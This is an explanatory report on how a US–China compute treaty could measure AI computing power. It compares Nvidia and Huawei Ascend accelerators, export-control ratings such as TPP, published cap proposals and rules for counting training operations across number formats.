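# Choosing compute treaty metrics when rival states run different accelerator hardware

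## What a compute cap measures and how Nvidia and Ascend hardware differ

A compute cap limits the computing power that a country, a company or a single project may devote to artificial intelligence. Caps appeal to arms controllers because advanced AI models take a lot of computing power to build and run, and because the chips that supply it are physical objects that someone must manufacture, house and power. A cap also needs a unit, and states may disagree about which one to use. A fishing treaty, for example, can limit tonnes of fish or numbers of boats, and a country with a few large trawlers will want a different rule from a country with many small ones.

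The United States and China would face that problem acutely. Nvidia is the leading American supplier of AI chips, and Huawei, which calls its AI chips Ascend, is the leading domestic designer in China. A current Nvidia chip does several times as much arithmetic as an Ascend chip, and Huawei makes up part of the difference by linking more chips together. If the two countries' holdings were equal in number of chips, they would therefore be very unequal in total arithmetic.

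### What an accelerator does

An accelerator is a chip that does the matrix arithmetic of AI, multiplying large tables of numbers, many at a time. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs and Huawei calls its own NPUs, but a treaty could treat them as the same kind of chip. An AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, the chips run examples through the model, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and calculate a small correction for every parameter. They repeat this an enormous number of times. During inference, when people use the finished model, the parameters stay fixed. The chips first process the whole prompt at once (prefill) and then produce the answer one word or word fragment at a time (decode).

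A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single elementary multiplication or addition. A training run uses a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second, a petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is a million teraFLOP/s.

A chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number and what those bits represent. FP16 and BF16 take 16 bits, FP8 takes 8 and FP4 takes 4. Fewer bits allow faster arithmetic with less precision. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the usual point of comparison, reaches 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8. Chips also differ in which formats they support. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), by the Huawei engineers Zuo, Lin and colleagues, reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C handles FP16,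 BF16 and 8-bit integers (INT8) but has no dedicated FP8 hardware. Even formats with the same number of bits can differ. Nvidia's NVFP4 and Huawei's HiF4 are both 4-bit formats that attach a scaling factor to each small block of numbers, but the block is 16 numbers long in NVFP4 and 64 in HiF4, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026).

A processor can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies the numbers. Next to the processor sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Its capacity, in gigabytes (GB), sets how much of a model fits on the chip, and its bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), sets how fast the processor can read it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them to produce each word fragment. At 8 bits per parameter, those 37 billion fill 37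 GB. The 910C's memory, which delivers 3.2 TB/s, needs about 12 milliseconds to supply them, while the processor could finish the arithmetic in well under a tenth of a millisecond. Operators can serve many users from each reading of the memory, but the imbalance explains why, as Zuo and colleagues note, memory bandwidth often limits decode, the stage that generates output, whereas training depends mainly on arithmetic speed.

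DeepSeek-R1 is 671 GB, too large for any single chip on sale, so several accelerators have to share it and pass intermediate results to each other. The rate at which a chip can pass these results is its interconnect bandwidth. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and the links between them can limit the speed of the whole system.

The word "chip" is also ambiguous, because a finished product is a package that may hold several pieces of silicon, called dies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, puts the maximum size of one processor die at about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power place two or more side by side. Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's 910C each have two. How much computing power fits on a die depends largely on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology. Nvidia's newest chips use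 a node from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that fits roughly 224 million transistors in a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for the best node in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

US export controls already rate AI chips with a single number, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × dense multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the inputs

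A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, hence the 2. Makers usually quote throughput with both operations counted, so in practice one multiplies the quoted teraFLOP/s by the number of bits:

- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000
- Ascend 910C: 752 × 16 = 12,032

The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't get a higher rating merely by working on smaller numbers. This works almost perfectly for the H100, whose 8-bit rating is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The word "dense" also matters, because some accelerators can skip zeros in the data and makers like to advertise the higher "sparse" figure. Nvidia lists its newest chip, Rubin, at 50 petaFLOP/s of sparse 4-bit throughput and 35 dense. Omitting the word from a treaty would raise that chip's rating by more than 40 per cent.

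An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, which is 989 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s, or a TPP of about 15,824. A B200 counts as 2.28 H100-equivalents and a 910C as 0.76. The unit makes it easy to add up different chips, but it reflects only their rated performance. Epoch AI, which uses it to compare Nvidia's and Huawei's output, cautions that it leaves out memory, networking and software. Its analysts think Huawei's chips probably fall short of their rating by more than Nvidia's do.

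### The chips on sale in late 2026

Rubin is the newest Nvidia generation that customers can buy. Huawei's counterpart is the Ascend 950, which uses the same die in two variants, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Huawei scheduled its Ascend 950 cloud service to open on 30 September 2026 in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

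An asterisk in the table marks an outside estimate or report. The other figures are the makers' own ratings or are calculated by dividing those ratings. All throughput figures are for dense operations, and interconnect figures include traffic in both directions.

| | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia Rubin | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput (teraFLOP/s) | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 | 752* | 425 | 425 |
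| 8-bit throughput (teraFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 5,000* | 17,500 | about 1,500, INT8 only* | 804 | 804 |
| 4-bit throughput (teraFLOP/s) | none | 10,000* | 35,000 | none | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| TPP at 16 bits | 15,824 | 36,000 | 64,000 | 12,032* | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 192 | 288 | 128* | 112 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.3 | 8.0 | 19.2 | 3.2* | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Interconnect (TB/s) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.78* | 2.0 (roadmap) | 1.7 |
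| Power (watts) | 700 | 1,000 | 2,300* | 700* | 600 | no per-chip figure |

Most of the H100 and B200 figures are Nvidia's ratings, taken from a specification table in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The table's 2,250 teraFLOP/s for the B200 is derived from Nvidia's rating of 18 petaFLOP/s for an eight-chip server. The B200's 8-bit and 4-bit figures are less well sourced, as they come from a cloud vendor's page, CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. They are slightly higher than the 4,500 and 9,000 teraFLOP/s obtained by doubling the 16-bit rate once and twice, probably because they describe the faster version that Nvidia puts in its rack systems. Rubin's power rating comes from a press report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, according to which it reportedly rose from 1,800 to 2,300 watts before launch.

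The running example depends most on the 910C's 16-bit peak of 752 teraFLOP/s, an outside estimate that Blablová and Rahman use. Other evidence supports it well. Zuo and colleagues report that each 910C processed 6,688 tokens (word fragments) a second in prefill, or 4.45 tokens a second per teraFLOP/s. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an 8-bit peak of about 1,503 teraFLOP/s, almost exactly twice 752. *Ascend to Science* (2026) reports a matrix multiplication that ran at 324 teraFLOP/s, 85.5 per cent of the 16-bit peak. That puts the peak at about 379 teraFLOP/s, which is consistent with one of the chip's two dies. The highest estimate comes from a round number that Huawei gave. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the keynote speech that set out the company's plans, Eric Xu (2025) credited a system of 384 of these chips with up to 300 petaFLOP/s, or 781 teraFLOP/s each.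 The 4 per cent difference between 752 and 781 is small compared with most of the disputes a treaty would have to settle.

Sources agree less on the 910C's link bandwidth. Blablová and Rahman list 540 gigabytes a second, while Tom's Hardware lists 784. The higher figure is more reliable because it matches the 196 gigabytes a second per die and per direction that Epoch AI takes from Huawei's engineers. *SMC-AI* (2026), a simulation study that ran on these chips, lists 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each die.

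Some Ascend 950 chips on sale fall short of the specifications Huawei announced. Xu promised 1 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 2 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits. Huawei now sells a server with eight 950DTs that it rates at 6.43 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 12.48 at 4 bits, or about 0.80 and 1.56 per chip. Each chip has 96 GB of memory, compared with the 144 GB Xu announced. The 950PR went on sale in a card with the same 1.56 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Yet Huawei rates its largest systems at up to 1 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits, which in a 1,024-chip configuration is 0.98 petaFLOP/s per chip, close to what Xu promised. The most likely explanation is that Huawei sells the same die in several speed grades, with different numbers of working cores. If so, the name "Ascend 950DT" would be too imprecise for a treaty to assign it a single rating.

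Nvidia's published figure for the internal bandwidth of the 72-chip Rubin rack also changed, from 260 TB/s in an earlier product brief to 216 TB/s on the current page. A treaty that cites specifications would have to specify the edition.

### Why the two fleets diverged

Much of the difference results from American policy. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The United States and its allies also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that these equipment controls have kept SMIC stuck at 7-nanometre-class manufacturing. Nvidia last used that class for the A100.

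Huawei's Xu told his audience that the Chinese mainland would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". His strategy was to use the available nodes and join many chips into a group that works almost as one computer, which Huawei calls a SuperPoD or supernode. The first large one had 384 chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, compared it with Nvidia's 72-chip rack and judged that having five times as many chips more than made up for each being one-third as fast as a Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200.

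The Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C it follows, which McGuire reads as a possible sign of trouble with domestic manufacturing. He reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, before that supply ended. Epoch AI offers a compatible explanation, which is that Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Smaller dies suffer less from the defects of an immature process. Memory is also scarce. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI's analysts think it is probably closer to the cheaper memory in ordinary devices, which would explain its low bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s.

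China's stock of chips includes a good deal of Nvidia equipment, so a unit that undercounts Ascend chips would undercount only part of the country's computing power. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory bandwidth.

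### Two reference fleets and four tests

To compare units it helps to hold something fixed. The running example is a pair of imaginary fleets: 100,000 Nvidia B200s (the Nvidia fleet) and 300,000 Ascend 910Cs (the Ascend fleet). Their peak 16-bit throughput is nearly identical:

- Nvidia fleet: 100,000 × 2,250 teraFLOP/s = 225 exaFLOP/s
- Ascend fleet: 300,000 × 752 teraFLOP/s = 225.6 exaFLOP/s

The two fleets come to about 227,500 and 228,100 H100-equivalents. With Huawei's rounder figure for the 910C, the Ascend fleet comes to 234 exaFLOP/s, and the two are still close.

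The Ascend fleet is a realistic size. It would fill 781 of the 384-chip supernodes, and Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 of them, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The equality between the fleets is artificial, however. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Real negotiators would face that gap. The reference fleets leave it out so that when a metric puts one fleet ahead, the cause is the metric and the hardware rather than the size of either side's industry.

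A unit for a treaty should pass four tests. One is fairness, which means that fleets able to do the same work should receive about the same count. The two reference fleets have equal peak 16-bit throughput, but the Chinese fleet has three times as many chips. If the treaty allowed each side 200,000 chips, the American side could double its fleet, to 450 exaFLOP/s, while the Chinese side would have to retire 100,000 chips and would keep 150 exaFLOP/s. Both governments would be in full compliance, but the American fleet would have three times the peak throughput of the Chinese one. Equal peak throughput doesn't guarantee fairness either, because chips differ in how much of their peak they deliver on real work.

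Each government also has to be able to measure the other's total in the chosen unit without relying on its word. The quantities that matter most to AI developers are not always ones an outsider can observe. A chip's specification sheet is easy to read, but it does not show how many of the chips exist.

The unit should also be hard to game, meaning that a party cannot add much useful capacity without raising its count. Definitions are a weak point. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it NVL72 in 2026, counting packages. The change was unrelated to any treaty, but under a cap on "chips" that didn't define the term, it could have cut the same rack's count from 144 to 72.

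Last, the unit should keep roughly the same meaning as new chips arrive. The H100-equivalent did so through the B200 generation, since a B200 is worth 2.3 H100s on 16-bit throughput and about 2.5 on 8-bit. It is less consistent for Rubin, because Nvidia raised that chip's low-precision speed far more than its 16-bit speed. One Rubin is worth 4.0 H100s at 16 bits and 8.8 at 8 bits, so if a treaty used H100-equivalents without naming the number format, the parties could disagree about the size of an American Rubin fleet by a factor of more than two.

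## Decide what the cap limits: a training run, a cluster or a national stock

A compute cap can apply to a single training run, to a cluster of linked chips or to all the chips in a country. Negotiators have to settle this before they choose a unit, because the choice rules out most units. A training run uses a certain number of operations, so a cap on runs needs a total, in FLOP. A cluster can work for a day or for years, so a cap on clusters needs a rate, such as FLOP/s or H100-equivalents. A national stock contains many models of chip, so a cap on it needs a rating for each chip that can be added up across models, such as TPP.

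Arms control treaties have limited both events and stocks. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons, and the START treaty of 1991 capped each side's deployed warheads at 6,000. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite both treaties in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

For computing, one formula connects the different kinds of cap:

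operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Suppose both reference fleets achieve 40 per cent of their peak. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then take the Nvidia fleet 129 days and the Ascend fleet 128. If the Ascend chips managed only 30 per cent, their run would take 171 days. Under a cap on runs, China would lose 43 days but could still train a model with as many operations as the United States. Under a cap on clusters or stocks, expressed in peak FLOP/s, the same shortfall would leave China with a quarter less delivered throughput for as long as the treaty lasted. A cap on runs is therefore the fairest when hardware is unequal, provided the parties agree how to count operations in different number formats. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody outside a data centre can see how many operations a run has used.

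A cap on the size of a training run doesn't limit how many runs a country carries out, or how much inference it does with the finished models. A cap on the size of a cluster doesn't limit how many clusters a country has, so under a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster, either reference fleet could operate in full if it were split into three. A cap on the national stock would limit the total, but the government could still devote the whole stock to one run.

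### The published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and do not specify a threshold. The other four, all from 2025, set numerical thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and the draft by Scher and colleagues. In the table, "regulated" means the activity needs a licence (Miotti, Aguirre) or monitoring (Scher).

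| Proposal | Run banned above (FLOP) | Run regulated above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Speed regulated above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16) |

The proposed bans on training runs have compute thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under the strictest proposal but would not need a licence under the two most permissive.

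Two proposals limit both the size of a training run and the speed of a cluster. The linking formula gives the time a developer would need to reach the run limit while obeying the speed limit. Miotti's speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s is about the speed of 4,400 B200s or 13,300 Ascend 910Cs. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at that limit would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations, so the run limit would matter only if a developer cheated or joined several clusters. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a cluster at that limit would need less than ten months, so inspectors enforcing Aguirre's version would have to count operations.

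Each of these thresholds limits a single training run or system rather than a national total, so the United States and China could comply with all of them and still own as many chips as they liked.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft is a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would hold a veto over the coalition's technical body, including over changes to the thresholds.

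The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and sets a lower limit, 10^23, for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. The post-training limit is lower because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Developers have released many of those openly, so a treaty could no longer withdraw them but might still prevent large modifications. Runs of up to 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Before a larger run, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the operations, and inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing.

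Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose to limit operations instead because these are relatively easy to define and measure. The developer or an on-site inspector can measure them easily, but a rival government watching from outside lacks the access to do so. The draft therefore adds a rule about hardware, which turns the limit on runs into a limit on clusters.

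This rule covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job or have links of more than 25 gigabits a second between their servers. Governments would have 120 days to bring every such cluster into declared facilities, and would update a register of the chips at least every 90 days. Both sides' flagship systems are well above the threshold. One of Huawei's 384-chip supernodes, for example, amounts to 292 H100-equivalents.

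The two halves of the draft fit together through the linking formula. Sixteen H100s have a peak of 15.8 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, and at 40 per cent utilisation they deliver 6.3. At that rate:

- 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days
- 10^23 FLOP takes about six months
- 10^24 FLOP takes about five years

An owner of undeclared chips could thus pass the monitoring threshold within weeks, but would need years for a banned run. Scher and colleagues accept the first risk because models trained with 10^22 operations have so far appeared harmless. For the same chips and thresholds, their own times are shorter by a factor of 2.5, at 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. Anyone who derives a cluster limit from a run limit has to write such assumptions into the treaty. The draft does this in part by counting operations either at their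 16-bit equivalent or one by one, whichever total is higher.

Scher and colleagues use H100-equivalents because they consider speed of operation the most relevant property of an AI chip, with memory and other properties important but less so overall. They offer no test of this ranking. It suits a treaty about training, because the time a run takes depends directly on the chips' speed, and weak memory or networking affects it only by lowering utilisation. The ranking would be harder to defend in a treaty about inference, where memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck. Their draft is aimed at training, but they acknowledge in its commentary that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control inference as well.

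The memory limit, though second in this ranking, determines how many chips of either reference type an owner may keep unmonitored. The computing limit alone would allow seven B200s or 21 Ascend 910Cs, which have almost the same total throughput. The memory limit reduces those numbers to six and ten, with the 910C falling further because it has a lot of memory for its speed. That leaves the American owner with 13.5 petaFLOP/s and the Chinese owner with 7.5. Neither government would care much about a gap this small, but a treaty that applied the same two tests to large clusters would put China at a serious disadvantage.

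A limit on training runs also gives developers a reason to split their runs. The draft's definitions do not expressly require successive rounds of post-training on the same model to be added together, so a developer could propose ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP in place of one illegal round of 9 × 10^23. Inspectors could refuse, since each round exceeds 10^22 FLOP and needs their approval. A treaty without that approval step would need a rule for adding the rounds together.

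### National allocations in the US diffusion rule

The closest precedent for a national cap is a US export control, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The Commerce Department issued it a week before the Biden administration left office. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for all its licensed imports from 2025 to the end of 2027. The US could double the allocation of a country that gave it security assurances.

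*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives a similar figure of 49,900. The reference fleets total 3.60 billion TPP for the Nvidia chips and 3.61 billion for the Ascend chips, so each is more than four and a half times the basic allocation.

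The same rule also controlled the export of unpublished model weights (the trained parameters) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Its drafters thus counted operations for a run and added up chip ratings for a country. With its whole allocation in one cluster at 40 per cent utilisation, a country could have performed 10^26 operations in about 59 days. Perkins Coie judged 10^26 operations to be roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had needed. A national cap of this size would therefore not have prevented a frontier training run unless the chips were spread among many owners.

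Countries could also exceed their allocations, because each company that met strict security conditions could obtain a separate allowance in each country. This allowance started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion in 2027, or from 40,000 to 320,000 H100-equivalents. The Bureau of Industry and Security set it about a year behind its estimate of the cluster size that the most advanced models would require. A country with two such companies could have reached 10.9 billion TPP in 2027, nearly 14 times its basic allocation.

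Counting chips was comparatively easy because the United States controlled the supply, and officials could add up the numbers in licence applications instead of searching for chips. A treaty with China would have to include Ascend chips that Huawei makes and sells in China, and Washington has no records of those sales. The diffusion rule also stopped counting chips that were lost, damaged or resold. Between rivals, that provision would encourage false reports of breakage. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

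A cap must also specify whose chips count towards it. The diffusion rule assigned chips to countries by location but to companies by ownership. An American company with the widest authorisation had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Companies from the allied group could place no more than 25 per cent of theirs outside that group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* also counts small purchases by ownership. It allows a single recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, and defines the recipient as the ultimate parent company so that a buyer cannot multiply the allowance through subsidiaries.

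A treaty that counted chips only by location would be easy to evade. If the owners of the Nvidia fleet moved half of it to a third country, the American total would fall from 3.6 to 1.8 billion TPP, but they could still use every chip over the internet. Chinese companies could also keep computing power out of China's total by renting foreign data centres.

No country had to keep to its allocation, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. American policy has since turned to the rental problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces controls on data centres in third countries but gives no unit or quantity. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote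 Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also restores earlier licence requirements for exports to several groups of countries.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China announced no limit on compute, and no unit for one, after their autumn meetings. At their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would qualify. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

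Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, so measuring computing power could not verify it. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

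## Count training operations across number formats

A treaty that caps training runs has to specify how to count operations, because two honest developers can reach very different totals for the same model. They may disagree about which computation belongs to the run and whether a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. The two reference fleets have opposite interests in how 4-bit operations are counted, because a B200 does 4-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, while an Ascend 910C has no 4-bit arithmetic.

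### How developers calculate the total

For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from three matrix multiplications in each layer of the model, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. The first produces the layer's output. The other two happen afterwards, when the chips work out how to correct the model. One passes the error back to the previous layer, and the other uses the error to calculate a correction to the layer's own parameters.

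Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only the active ones. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10^24 operations. Using all 550 billion parameters would give ten times as many, enough to require a licence under the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre.

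A developer can also estimate the total from the hardware, using the linking formula. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models, issued in July 2025, accept either method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30 per cent. The two methods give different totals when chips repeat work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when the corrections need them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations to the 6 that the standard formula counts per parameter per token, so a count of what the chips did would be a third higher. The guidelines sensibly exclude this recomputation because it adds nothing to the model, but an inspector who measured the hardware's activity would have to subtract it.

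Generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a developer uses a model of the same size and keeps one in ten samples, generation takes more than three times as many operations as training on the samples it keeps. The Commission's guidelines count all the operations used for generation, including those for discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible.

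They do not count failed experiments, reward models (which grade another model's answers) or the training of teacher models, which a new model learns to imitate. Leaving out teacher models would be a serious weakness in a treaty. Nvidia trained more than ten specialised teacher models and distilled their abilities into Nemotron 3 Ultra. If a treaty's cap left them out too, a developer could do much of the training in teacher models that each stay below the limit.

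California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces its successes, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also covers reinforcement learning, and it adds large searches for the best training settings if they update a model's parameters. Its definition of a training run doesn't mention generating data. Negotiators could close these gaps by combining the EU's rule on synthetic data with the draft's rule on searches, but they would have to write their own rule for teacher models.

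### Three rules for number formats

The simplest rule is to count every operation as one, whatever its precision, and the European Commission's guidelines expressly tell developers to do this. The Commission uses the total to decide which models are general-purpose, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still reports that threshold as current.

SB 53 also doesn't weight operations by format, and it counts "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations would matter in a treaty with China, because the 910C's only 8-bit format is INT8, and researchers have developed methods for training in INT8. A cap on floating-point operations alone would not count INT8 training operations. The distinction between integer and floating-point formats nearly disappears at 4 bits. Huawei's HiF4 is nominally a floating-point format, but the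 values it can store within a small group are evenly spaced, as integers are.

Another option is to weight operations by bit length. A 16-bit operation would count as one, an 8-bit operation as half and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. TPP, the export-control rating for chips, uses the same weighting.

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses a hybrid count, the higher of the FP16-equivalent and actual totals. It doesn't define equivalence, but scaling by bit length is the natural reading, since the draft rates chips by TPP. On that reading, the hybrid matches plain counting for formats of 16 bits or fewer and differs only for wider ones, where a 32-bit operation would count as two. Modern training runs use little 32-bit arithmetic, so in practice the draft counts every operation as one.

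The table applies all three rules to a run of 10^27 operations, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and a B200 peak of 9 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, four times its 16-bit peak. The last column is more realistic for Nvidia's hardware than the middle one, because developers who train in 4 bits keep part of the model in 16 bits.

| | BF16 on the Ascend fleet | FP4 on the Nvidia fleet | 85% FP4 and 15% BF16 on the Nvidia fleet |
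|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 128 days | 32 days | 47 days |
| Every operation counts as one | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Weighted by bit length | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Higher of the two | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |

With bit weighting, a developer can perform more operations under a cap by using fewer bits. If the limit were 10^27, the American developer could perform 2.8 × 10^27 operations in the mixed format, or 4 × 10^27 entirely in FP4. The Chinese developer would have to stop at 10^27 in BF16, or 2 × 10^27 if it could train in INT8. Under either of the other rules, both developers would reach the limit after the same number of operations, though the American one would finish sooner.

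Bit weighting's one real advantage is that it is easier to check. An H100 or a B200 has almost the same TPP in every format it supports, so an inspector who knew how many chips had run, for how long and at what utilisation could calculate the weighted total without knowing the format. To count operations without weighting, the inspector would also need to know the format. In one worked example from the Commission's guidelines, a language model took 370,000 H100-hours, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 operations assuming the 16-bit peak and 50 per cent utilisation. In FP8, the same hours could have supplied 1.3 × 10^24. To establish the format, inspectors might have to rerun part of the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses this method among others.

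A weighted rule would also give developers a reason to misdescribe their arithmetic. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Huawei's researchers rounded numbers to 4-bit values but multiplied them on BF16 hardware, because their chips had no 4-bit circuits. A developer could call such a run "4-bit training" and have its operations counted at the lower 4-bit weight. The treaty would have to define a run's format as the one in which the chip multiplies.

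### How well models train in fewer bits

The choice between the rules depends largely on how much a low-precision operation contributes to training. Training in 8 bits is established practice. DeepSeek, for example, used FP8 for DeepSeek-V3. Training in 4 bits is harder, because a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. The block scaling factors in formats such as NVFP4 widen the range, but one unusually large number in a block can then make its neighbours round to zero. If rounding is also biased in one direction, the error accumulates over a long run.

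Nvidia's engineers deal with the outliers by mixing the numbers mathematically before rounding, which spreads large values more evenly. They prevent the bias by rounding some numbers up or down at random, with the odds set so that the errors average out. They also keep the most sensitive layers in a wider format.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a model with 12 billion parameters, trained with these methods on 10 trillion tokens, scored about as well as an FP8 version on most tests. Only a small difference in loss (the error that training tries to reduce) appeared late in the run. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) found that the losses of NVFP4 and BF16 versions of a model with 8 billion active parameters differed by less than 0.6 per cent, a smaller gap than for a model with 3 billion.

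Nemotron 3 Ultra provides the evidence closest to the scale a treaty would regulate. Training a second model of that size in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia took copies of the partly trained model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4 per cent higher than that of the BF16 copies. This comparison is weaker than one with a model trained in BF16 from the start, since any lasting damage from the early 4-bit training would affect both versions. Each of these checks took about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, so the draft treaty would have required inspectors to approve every one.

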